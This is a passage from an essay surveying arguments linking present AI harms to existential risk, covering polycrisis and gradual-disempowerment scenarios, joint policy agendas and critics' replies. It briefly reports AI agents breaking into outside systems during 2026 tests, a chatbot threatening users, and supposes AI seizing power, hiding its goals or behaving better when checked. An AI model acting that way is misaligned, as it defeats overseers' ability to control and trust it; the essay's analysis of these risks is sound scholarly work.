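*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes in more detail how harms might combine. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and that the result will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. The model assumes a fairly familiar world, in which no single government or company dominates, change is slow enough for people to keep up, and no AI pursues a goal as insatiably as the paperclip maximizer does.

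The claim about interaction depends mostly on harms that weaken society's ability to deal with other harms. Bales describes four ways in which this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state.
- Responding to repeated attacks and accidents could use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people in gated communities with private hospitals might not notice the damage, or might have little reason to act.
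- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

From there, Bales sees three paths to existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain lasting control over everyone else. Competing groups could hand over so many decisions to AI systems that nobody is in charge, with the systems pursuing easily measured targets, such as economic output, at the expense of human well-being. Or AI systems could seize power from a society too disorganized to resist them. This last path combines the accumulative and decisive hypotheses, because a takeover that would fail today might succeed after years of unrest and distrust. Someone who worries only about takeovers therefore still has a reason to care about the harms that come first.

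Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make a more modest claim. They use Ord's concept of an existential risk factor, which is something that may not destroy humanity itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. The standard example is a war between great powers. It might leave humanity's prospects intact, but it could push the countries involved to use nuclear weapons or develop deadlier ones.

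They argue that AI already contributes to several such factors. Social media companies use it to choose posts that hold people's attention, which spreads falsehoods about vaccines and climate change and makes it harder for the public to cooperate in an emergency. Surveillance technology makes a stable, repressive regime more feasible. Rivalry over AI could raise tensions between nuclear powers, encourage states to build biological weapons, and lead developers to cut corners on safety. International safeguards against some of these dangers are weak; the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, had an annual budget of only $1.4 million at the time.

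In most of these cases, something other than AI does the final damage, such as a pathogen or a nuclear winter. This makes the argument easier to accept, since it requires only that AI makes an existing danger somewhat worse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen diagrammed the causal links and found that tension between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk they considered, but they call any comparison of magnitudes based on the diagram "speculative at best".

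### Gradual disempowerment

Humanity might also lose control without a shock, a takeover or even a malfunction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states currently serve people reasonably well. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but also simply because the systems need their work. Labor has received about 60 percent of US economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of that output. Companies therefore need people as both workers and customers, governments need their taxes, and even dictators need soldiers, who can refuse orders.

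If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions would need people less. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so can more easily ignore them. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and used AI for its police and army would have even less reason to listen to its citizens.

They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people remain comfortable, perhaps on a government income, but AI systems make most of the important decisions. Elections may continue while politicians rely on AI to advise on, write and interpret laws. In the absolute case, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Chin draws on this scenario to trace a path from AI capability through job losses to people who can't meet their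 basic needs. Because no single event marks the point of failure, much of the risk management has to happen late in the path, by controlling how AI enters the economy and making sure people's needs are met.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice and stop this process because competition would push firms and countries to hand over control, as in Critch and Russell's production web, and AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. A remedy for one problem could also create another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would have money again, but they would rely for it on a state that no longer needed them. By the time they wanted to reverse the change, they might have lost the leverage that strikes, taxes and military service once gave them.

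This is an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, since humanity would permanently lose the ability to direct its own future. Competition and the loss of leverage prevent correction even if every AI system does what its owner asked, so the scenario doesn't require a misaligned AI that resists its operators. Permanence is the hardest part to establish. The argument explains why people would have less power to change course, but not why they would never regain it.

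Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for modeling only the feedback that makes risks worse. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, so scenarios in which society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition are unlikely to come true as written. The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and explain why they expect it to fail, and Kasirzadeh describes citizens who resist surveillance, though governments respond by watching them more closely. But neither work gives much evidence that resistance would keep failing in every country throughout the process.

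Resistance wouldn't necessarily make the future safer, either. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social upheaval that people cause because they expect very advanced AI. It could happen before anyone has built such AI. Fear of mass unemployment could lead to sensible laws, but also to violent conflict.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list misaligned takeover, accumulative collapse and gradual takeover by aligned AI as separate hypotheses, and say that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. Their claim is convincing for misaligned takeover, which depends on the goals and abilities of AI systems, but less so for the other two, because both assume that society fails to correct its course over many years. Anyone persuaded by Jedlička therefore has a reason to doubt both.

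### An illustrative calculation of expected deaths

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is then 80 million. If a present harm, such as misinformation that slows governments' response to emergencies, raises that chance to 1.1 percent, it adds 8 million expected deaths. Even if the same misinformation also killed 1,000 people directly, nearly all of the expected deaths it caused would come from its small effect on the chance of extinction.

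The calculation treats extinction as the end of a scale. A 10 percent chance of killing 800 million people also comes to 80 million expected deaths, so by this measure it is as bad as a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Anyone who agrees with Parfit will think the measure leaves out the most important loss. If future people are counted, using Bostrom's conservative figure of 10<sup>16</sup> lives, the expected loss from the extra 0.1 percentage points rises from 8 million lives to 10 trillion.

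One objection is that such probabilities have no sound basis, because there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction to count. Kasirzadeh notes that data on unprecedented risks is scarce or unreliable, and that such a many-sided threat is difficult to express in numbers. The figure of 0.1 points is even harder to defend than the 1 percent, since it requires estimating how much one social problem changes the chance of an event that has never happened.

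An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies compares this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a doubter should believe in God because the penalty for being wrong is eternal damnation. In both cases, the size of the loss makes up for its low probability. The essay adds that people aren't powerful enough to build a weapon that would kill everyone, and that they can recover from their mistakes. But these are also judgments about probability, and they have no better statistical basis than the 1 percent.

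The usual reply is that the numbers don't have to be precise or high. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen observe that preventing an improbable existential catastrophe can still be extremely valuable. Even if the present harm in the example raised the chance of extinction by only one in a million, a thousandth of the original assumption, it would add 8,000 expected deaths. A government that refuses to estimate the chance still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it, and if it spends nothing, it acts as though the chance were close to zero.

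This reply works if people know that the harm makes extinction more likely, which they often don't. Bales acknowledges that dramatic AI accidents might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms. If a present harm frightened governments into action and lowered the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, by the same arithmetic it would prevent 8 million expected deaths. When people don't know whether a harm raises or lowers the chance of extinction, its direct damage is a much firmer reason to reduce it than its effect on extinction risk.

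### Whether bias or misinformation could lead that far

The argument linking misinformation to existential risk is stronger than the one for bias. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a path with identifiable steps. Recommendation algorithms spread false claims, people who believe the claims refuse vaccines or ignore quarantine, and a pandemic kills more people than it otherwise would. Conspiracy theories about vaccines spread widely on social media during COVID-19, so the early steps have some precedent.

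Misinformation about a pandemic could contribute to an existential catastrophe only if the pathogen were capable of killing nearly everyone or causing a permanent collapse, and if the public's response determined whether that happened. People might also become less willing to believe false claims about a disease that was killing their neighbors. Even some of the smaller effects of misinformation are uncertain. Bales noted in early 2025 that disinformation campaigns had plausibly done little to change election results so far, though that could change as AI improved.

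Bias barely appears in this literature. Kasirzadeh lists discrimination as a social risk but doesn't include it among the five that make up MISTER, and she says that not all social risks have existential implications. Her scenario includes discriminatory profiling as an infringement of rights, but she doesn't explain how it makes the blackouts or the wars worse. Bias is also missing from Bales's list of harms and from the main links in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram.

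Bias could conceivably lead to an existential catastrophe. Biased hiring software might keep a minority out of good jobs, the resentment might make people receptive to propaganda, and the resulting unrest might weaken a state just before a crisis. Each step is possible, but none of these works provides evidence that the whole sequence is likely. There is some evidence that misinformation could make a disaster worse, but none that it could make one existential.

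Bales claims only plausibility, and compares the paper's method to that of NASA engineers, who consider how a mission might fail without having to prove that it will. This is a reasonable standard for deciding what to investigate, but a chain of plausible steps can be improbable as a whole. If each of Bales's three claims had a 10 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be 0.1 percent. Plausibility therefore doesn't justify telling the public that disinformation is likely to end civilization. But a 0.1 percent chance of extinction would still mean 8 million expected deaths, which explains why Bales considers plausibility enough to justify further research.

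Researchers could in principle gather better evidence. Kasirzadeh proposes computer models of how disruptions spread and reinforce one another, which researchers would have to check against historical data and controlled experiments. She says researchers still don't know which early warning signs would show that a society was approaching collapse. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more specific measurements, including the shares of economic output that go to human labor and to AI, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. If labor's share stayed near 60 percent after AI had spread through most industries, that would be evidence against their account of the economy. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues propose a similar test for the path from discrimination to collapse.

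## The argument for addressing present and extreme risks together

Nobody has to believe that biased hiring software could end civilization to think that governments should deal with bias and extinction risk together. People who favor a joint approach usually combine four claims:

- Societies can handle several risks at once.
- Present harms and extreme risks have some of the same causes.
- Some remedies reduce both.
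- Neglecting small harms makes large ones more likely.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and one can be true while another is false. Society can address both present and extreme risks even if their causes differ, just as a city can pay for both flood defenses and a fire service.

Proposals to join the two kinds of work are older than the 2023 statement. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, tried to reconcile "presentists" with "futurists". Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the split a mistake. They argued that today's policies and collaborations could affect long-term outcomes, and that people who work on immediate problems could use forecasting and contingency planning from long-term research. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*,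 questioned the labels "near-term" and "long-term". Researchers also differ over how capable the AI in question is, how certain its effects are and how extreme they would be, so a simple division between near and long term describes their disagreements poorly.

Research practice remains divided between AI safety and AI ethics. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) classed about 95 percent of the safety and ethics papers they examined as disengaged from the other field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that none of 2,182 safety papers named Black communities.

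### Handling several risks at once

Hendrycks and colleagues defend the first claim by analogy. Medical researchers study many diseases at the same time, and governments work on both climate change and nuclear war. Brauner and Chan, who had helped write the 2023 statement and collect signatures for it, also draw on climate change in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They argue that countries have to reduce air pollution and cope with current disasters while preparing for worse weather, and that climate policy routinely looks 20 years ahead, which is about when some experts expect AI to surpass people.

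In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) suggest a procedure from corporate risk management. An organization estimates how likely each risk is, how much damage it would do and how much more could be done to control it, then places the risks on a grid of likelihood and impact. Sætra and Danaher tentatively rate extinction from runaway AI as low likelihood and very high impact, and bias as extremely high likelihood and lower impact. Effort should then be proportionate to each risk, and the responses should fit together. A chemical company, for example, can prevent spills this year while preparing for the day when its carbon-intensive business is no longer viable.

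Putting a risk on the grid doesn't commit anyone to spending money on it. The standard options are to tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A company could therefore acknowledge the extinction warning and tolerate the risk for now.

This procedure shows that one organization can consider both kinds of risk, but a chemical company's board controls its whole budget, and no comparable body divides research money, public attention and legislative time among AI risks. Sætra and Danaher accept that attention may be scarce and think the two sides could discuss how scarce it is. They also acknowledge that some people regard the choice of which risks to measure as political, so those people would see the grid as part of the dispute.

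### Causes in common

Brauner and Chan make the stronger claim that present harms and extinction risk share root causes. One is that developers don't know how to build AI systems that reliably do what they intend. For example, a US health-care algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for medical need and discriminated against Black patients because less had been spent on them. A far more capable system with the wrong objective might pursue it in ways that harm humanity.

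In both cases the system aims at the wrong target, but the fixes could be very different. Once analysts find the error in the health-care algorithm, they can replace spending with a better measure of illness and check the results. Developers might never find the error in a system that hid its goals. Unreliable design also doesn't explain every present harm. Critch and Russell point out that racism, misinformation and election interference can come from people misusing systems that work as intended, or from several systems interacting.

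The other root cause Brauner and Chan identify is competitive pressure combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed to release its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. The same pressure could lead companies to build more general systems, test them less and give them more autonomy, until AI controls much of industry, management and the military. Brauner and Chan also cite the Dutch tax authority, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud after it replaced human judgment with AI to improve efficiency. A tax authority has no competitors, though, so this case is evidence about accountability rather than competition.

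Researchers in both fields largely accept that competition undermines precautions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers writing about race incentives mostly agree on this but disagree about whether companies and states could make credible, enforceable promises to cooperate.

Companies also become harder to hold accountable as they grow. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how Australia proposed in 2021 to make Facebook and Google pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia before the parties reached an agreement. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, treats the power of AI companies as the root cause of AI's harms, existential or not. Corporate power would explain why a company can ignore both its ethics team and its safety team, but it is a poor explanation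 for harm caused by a terrorist group using a freely available model.

Critch and Russell trace both present and extreme risks to a lack of responsibility. In their story about arrest predictions, algorithms unfairly disempower some people. In their story about the production web, automated companies disempower everyone. Regulators fail in both stories. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration tests and classifies products whose harm no single customer could detect, while no agency with similar reach examines algorithms. Two invented stories can't establish a common cause, but the paper also mentions two real industries, oil and tobacco, that people built and then struggled to regulate.

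### Testing the remedies at both ends

In June 2023 the Center for AI Safety endorsed three policies that others had proposed for present harms. Two came from the policy brief behind the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk should not be excluded from EU AI Act* ("GPAI" is general-purpose AI). The leaders of that brief included Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the focus on extinction. The other policy came from the draft EU AI Act. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* gives reasons of both kinds for each:

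| Policy | Present harms | Later risks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | Redress for bias and misinformation | An incentive for companies to make safety a priority |
| Scrutiny of training data and design | Less bias, and protection for copyright holders | Fewer badly specified goals, and slower growth in AI capabilities |
| Human oversight | People can correct biased or false outputs | People can detect and disable hazardous systems |

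Liability works well when biased software rejects a job applicant. The applicant can sue, a court can put a value on the loss and the company can pay, so the company has a reason to test its software first. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue or pay. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate, and proposes punitive damages that companies would pay before any such catastrophe.

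Suppose an AI agent escapes its operators' control and does $5 million in damage. A court finds that the escape also had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $50 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from that catastrophe is $50 million, so on this approach the company might pay $55 million instead of $5 million. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil's framework also includes strict liability, which makes companies pay even if they were careful, and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

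The court would need a probability that nobody can estimate well, and a smaller accident would have to happen first. Weil acknowledged on the website of LawAI, a legal think tank, that liability doesn't handle catastrophic risks well if smaller accidents are unlikely to come first. A commenter on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* also acknowledged that companies might eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. The commenter would therefore base punitive damages on how closely preventing the small accident is related to preventing the large one.

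Inspecting training data helps more with bias than with loss of control. An inspector can check whether a medical data set leaves out some groups of patients. But a model's goals also depend on what developers reward during training, which an inspector couldn't learn from the data, and the Center said only that rules on training data "may" help with badly specified goals. Inspection is more likely to help against malicious use, since an inspector could tell developers to remove instructions for making pathogens.

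Human oversight helps when a caseworker has the time and information to overrule an algorithm's fraud score. It is less dependable against a very capable AI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that events might move too fast for anyone to intervene, that society might depend on the system too heavily to switch it off, or that its users might resist. Competition would also push companies to drop oversight, as in the production web scenario, unless the law required all of them to keep it.

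Brauner and Chan also call for human oversight of critical decisions, and would avoid uses as dangerous as lethal autonomous weapons. They propose three other interventions:

- *Public control of computing power and data*: Governments would monitor large uses of computing power. This could expose a company training a dangerous model, but not an agency that scores benefit claims on an ordinary server. Control over data would do more for the people whose claims the agency scores.
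- *Independent audits*: Auditors have already found bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan hope they could also catch AI systems that evade human control or copy themselves.
- *More money for safety, transparency and research on social impacts*: This would help at both ends, though someone would still have to divide the money.

Audits come closest to serving the whole range of risks, because auditors need access, independence and legal backing whatever they are looking for. The tests themselves are less transferable, because a misaligned AI agent might behave better when someone is checking it, which a facial recognition system doesn't do. Researchers in both AI ethics and AI safety also doubt that existing tests measure the right thing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite ethics researchers who complain that many benchmarks never clearly define what they measure. They also cite a safety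 paper which found that a tool for detecting whether a model treats a sentence as true might only detect whether the sentence contains a negation. The AI Now brief warns that narrow evaluations could turn into a "superficial checkbox exercise".

The Center and AI Now could support the same policies without agreeing about extinction. Stix and Maas (2021) had recommended this kind of cooperation in *Bridging the Gap*, calling it an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people who need to act on a practical problem set aside a disagreement about principles that they can't resolve soon. Stix and Maas note that agreements of this kind made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

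They suggested four areas of work on AI: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and protection of people from opaque systems that shape what they see and value. One person might support work on the last area because companies manipulate consumers today, and another because a future regime could use such systems to make its values permanent.

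Stix and Maas also argue that divided experts lose influence because politicians come to see them as competing interest groups. They contrast nanotechnology researchers who quarreled publicly in 2003 with the scientists who united against missile defenses and helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. These two selected cases suggest that unity helps, but they can't show how much it mattered.

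They acknowledge that their proposal has limits. An agreement may break down when AI changes, because nobody has worked out where it stops applying. It may also end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. They think the worst outcome would be agreement on a principle as vague as "responsible AI", which would hide the disagreement without producing any action. The Center's three policies are more specific, but lawmakers would still have to decide who pays, who inspects and who can overrule an AI system.

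### How small harms might lead to large ones

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that their four causes of catastrophe can trigger one another. In the hospital case, a race led to poor security, which led to malicious use. In another chain, a company under competitive pressure has a weak safety culture, and its researchers mistake improvements in a model's general abilities for progress on safety. Their work speeds up AI development, which leaves less time to learn how to control the next model and puts more pressure on rivals. Eventually a company releases a powerful system that people can't control. In a third chain, military competition produces more autonomous weapons, which would make a later loss of control deadlier.

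If these chains are realistic, a government could break some of them early, for example by setting a security standard in the hospital case. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that people who want to reduce existential risk should add such broad measures to targeted ones, such as technical research on controlling AI. But they don't think broad measures are enough, and they think rogue AI requires proportionately more technical work than the other three causes.

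They also argue that ignoring ongoing harms makes them seem normal and could lead people to "drift into danger". A company that releases an abusive chatbot and suffers no consequences may test the next one less carefully. By the time its products can do serious damage, poor testing may be routine.

This is an argument against neglecting small harms, but it doesn't imply that every small harm brings a catastrophe closer. Bales acknowledged that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation instead. Stix and Maas add that surveillance, job automation and military AI will probably become more disruptive as the technology improves, so rules that work now could stay useful for longer than it seems.

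Hendrycks and colleagues don't estimate how likely any link in their chains is, and most of the chains end with a catastrophe or a loss of control. Like the accumulative scenarios, they largely leave unexplained why the harm would be permanent, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires any existential pathway to explain. The chains therefore support action against catastrophic risk more than against existential risk, and they give little reason to act on hiring bias.

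### Where the agendas conflict

Some remedies for one risk make another worse. The best-known example is the open release of model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take them back. This alarms people who worry about engineered pathogens, but people who worry about corporate power see a benefit, because outsiders can study the model and use it without depending on one company. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say the central disagreement is about how much centralized control over AI is justified, and that technical answers are still missing.

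The usual compromise is staged release, in which developers start with a small group of users and widen access if nothing goes wrong. Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya, whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote, argued in 2019 that the risks depend on what developers release, when and how. Staged release helps when the model stays on the company's computers. It only postpones the decision about whether to publish the weights, which is irreversible, and people who agree on the principle of responsible release can still disagree about a particular model.

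Secrecy causes a similar conflict. Ethics researchers want companies to disclose where their training data came from and how they built their models. But Weil points out that details of an advanced model and its training can help slower companies catch up, which may push the leaders to hurry. The independent auditors that Brauner and Chan propose could partly resolve this by inspecting confidential material without publishing it, though a person denied a loan by an algorithm would then have to trust the auditors.

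Measures against extinction can also concentrate power. Hendrycks and colleagues want to restrict access to the most dangerous AI systems and recommend that major countries share an off-switch for emergencies. Yet they also warn that AI could help a totalitarian regime stay in power forever, so a measure against one existential risk might increase another. Brauner and Chan's answer is democratic oversight of computing power and data. This condition is reasonable but would be hard to meet in a country that isn't a democracy.

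The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies, whose harms included inequality. It recommends making society more resilient instead. Resilience could limit the damage from cyberattacks and disinformation, but it would be little use against a superintelligent AI that had already taken control. People who postpone the debate over how likely such an AI is will therefore have to return to it when they choose between resilience and drastic measures.

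Goals can also conflict within a single model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalized groups, and a proof that making a system both private and robust to attack is harder than achieving either alone. They recommend studying how such safeguards interact and who is harmed. When researchers in the two fields favor incompatible measures, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask them to separate disputes about facts from conflicts of values, so that they can cooperate without pretending to agree.

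Political loyalties make cooperation harder. According to Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, the harms that ethics researchers emphasize echo left-wing concerns, while many people focused on extreme risks are closer to libertarians in the technology industry or to national security hawks. Both camps face opposition from large technology companies and investors. One investor's manifesto lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" together as things to resist. This shared opposition gives the camps a reason to form an alliance, but they would still have to agree on what to ask for. Sætra and Danaher see a slim chance that even critics who think talk of existential risk serves a sinister agenda would join a temporary truce, perhaps to win algorithm audits or a ban on military uses of AI.

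## How critics read the framing, and the replies

Some critics suspect an agenda behind talk of existential risk. Some of them attribute it to AI companies advertising their products, and others to beliefs about humanity's future that took hold in Silicon Valley decades ago. Other critics accept that the warnings are sincere but think the people giving them are wrong about where the danger lies or overestimate AI's abilities. Only some of these criticisms bear on whether the risk exists, since a company could profit from warning about a real danger.

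### Advertising and regulation

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the self-interest criticism in the magazine Undark in 2023. He argued that AI companies have reason to talk about extinction because it's cheap and it's good advertising. They can respond to a hypothetical threat with white papers, workshops and donations to computer science labs, while reducing bias, job losses or energy use takes staff and money that shareholders would rather keep. Customers who hear that a product could end civilization may also conclude that it is very powerful and that they need it.

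On the day the Center for AI Safety released its statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the industry leaders who signed it had proposed rules that would cement their own power. For example, OpenAI could afford expensive safety tests more easily than a start-up could.

Calo noted that Sam Altman, who signed the statement, had also told the European Union that OpenAI would leave if regulation became too burdensome. This suggests that the company wanted light rules, but not that it made up the statement's warning. Calo thinks most signatories are genuinely worried, and his argument about who benefits from the public's attention doesn't depend on anyone lying.

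Defenders of the statement often reply that most signatories were academics. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) makes this reply more carefully, pointing out that the list includes academics, politicians, philanthropists and members of civil society groups, many of whom don't share the executives' interests. Tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products, and a company that emphasizes the danger of extinction may lead politicians to regulate it more strictly. Academics aren't entirely disinterested, since some of them run the labs that Calo expects to receive donations, but self-interest is a poor explanation for the list as a whole.

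Commercial interests can also favor skepticism. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved people's full attention. A Google vice president co-wrote a prominent skeptical essay. On the other side, one of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extinction risk. Rejecting every argument that suits its author's employer would mean rejecting many arguments on both sides.

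The criticism returned in 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during tests and Dario Amodei had called for AI companies to "pace the frontier". Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, argued that predictions of apocalypse attract funding and that a slowdown might benefit certain companies. Stratechery's *Technology and Society* page describes Amodei's proposal as unrealistic and mostly aimed at political control of AI. But Houser also welcomed more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation, which a campaign designed to avoid regulation would be unlikely to produce. The rules a company supports or opposes are better evidence of its motives than its warnings are.

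Companies can benefit from promises about AI as well as from warnings about it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that constantly claiming that AGI is close skews debates about how AI affects society and makes AI's current path look inevitable. This criticism applies even when nobody mentions extinction.

### The beliefs behind the race to build AGI

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of movements they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Extropians add the hope of endless progress, singularitarians the hope of superintelligent machines, and cosmists the hope of settling space. "Rationalism" here means an online community devoted to better reasoning.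 Longtermists hold that improving the distant future is a key moral priority.

Gebru and Torres argued in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that the values behind much of the race to build AGI go back to Anglo-American eugenics, the twentieth-century attempt to "improve" populations by controlling who had children. In their view, the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They think this leads to systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while developers use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

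These critics therefore object mainly to the effort to build AGI, and the extinction warning matters mostly as part of the justification for it. In the introduction to its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, asks how AGI became a dominant goal and mocks executives who promise utopia for $7 trillion.

The definition of existential risk is some of the best evidence that ideology shapes the framing. Bostrom's definition includes permanent stagnation, so a farming society that lived peacefully for a million years would count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who doesn't already value technological expansion has little reason to class that outcome with human extinction.

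The criticism is much weaker against the 2023 statement, which mentions only extinction. A person can want to prevent the deaths of 8 billion people without holding any view about space settlement or future generations. The origins of a belief also don't settle whether it is true, so astronomers would have to check an asteroid's path even if a eugenicist were the first to warn of it.

The label also covers people who disagree with one another. Some are trying to build AGI as fast as they can, and others want governments to forbid it. Globaia, which published a simplified guide to the paper's terms, cautions that not everyone associated with these movements holds all the views described, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these movements. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on well-defined tasks, for which they can develop safety procedures, instead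 of a system meant to do everything, and a person who fears extinction could support the same recommendation.

### "Rogue humans" before rogue AI

Lazar and colleagues think the greatest dangers of technology have come from people who used it to gain power and wealth. They expect that a "rogue human" with AI's help could probably do any harm a rogue AI might do, and do it much earlier. This seems right for an engineered pathogen, because a terrorist with a motive and a laboratory might need only advice from the AI. It is less convincing for the production web, in which nobody intends any harm.

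Critics also argue that the signatories face a dilemma. If existing AI systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to governments. If such systems are still far off, more urgent risks should come first.

Both halves of the dilemma have an answer. A company's leaders could sincerely fear the technology and still ask for rules that bind everyone, because if their company shut down alone, its rivals would continue. One reader made a similar point about collective action in a comment below Calo's essay. A distant danger can also need early work, as climate change does, but that doesn't show that extinction is as pressing as a pandemic already in progress, which was the statement's comparison. Lazar and colleagues would still include extreme risks in the discussion and take precautions against them. They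 also ask whether there is a democratic majority anywhere for building such systems at all, a question that is easily missed in a debate about how to make them safe.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, one of Lazar's co-authors, and Sayash Kapoor developed a fuller alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades as people built products and reorganized their work. They reject the view that AI is a separate species with a will of its own.

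Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the true risk is zero. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers put its chance of hitting Earth in 2032 at about 2 percent, but it was either on course or it wasn't, and more measurements settled which. By contrast, an analyst who gives nuclear war a 10 percent chance is mostly expressing uncertainty about how events will unfold, which further observation is unlikely to remove.

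*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects classing some risks as speculative and then giving them low priority. The asteroid example partly supports this position. Astronomers kept watching because there was a 2 percent chance of impact, and if further measurements had shown that an impact was likely, governments would have needed time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymakers to make reducing uncertainty a major goal, so the dispute is largely about how much to prepare while the risks remain uncertain.

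"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, entrenched bias, inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power matter far more than the catastrophic risks, because these harms come from people and organizations pursuing their own interests. The paper notes a similarity to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. But her scenario relies heavily on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, while the paper's concern is "the current path of capitalism", and it doubts that the result would be existential.

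These critics are confident that misalignment can be managed because organizations test technology before they trust it. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone lets it run a factory. The critics treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, and say developers can also use AI to detect it.

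This argument assumes that testing is fairly safe, but the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking.

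Kapoor and Narayanan think other parts of their account held up. The agents' behavior became widely known while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. They take this as support for their view that change is gradual, so society gets warnings and can react. This is reasonable evidence about the agents of 2026, but a more capable agent might hide its tracks better. Kapoor and Narayanan now want companies to be liable for what their agents do and to invest more in controlling them. They expect extra money to achieve more there than in research on alignment, which tries to give AI the right goals.

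The revision brings them closer to the safety community on technical measures, but less so on government power. In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* set out their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI might justify keeping dangerous products off the market. They describe an intervention as more extraordinary the more it does the following:

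- restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm;
- limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm;
- bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency orders.

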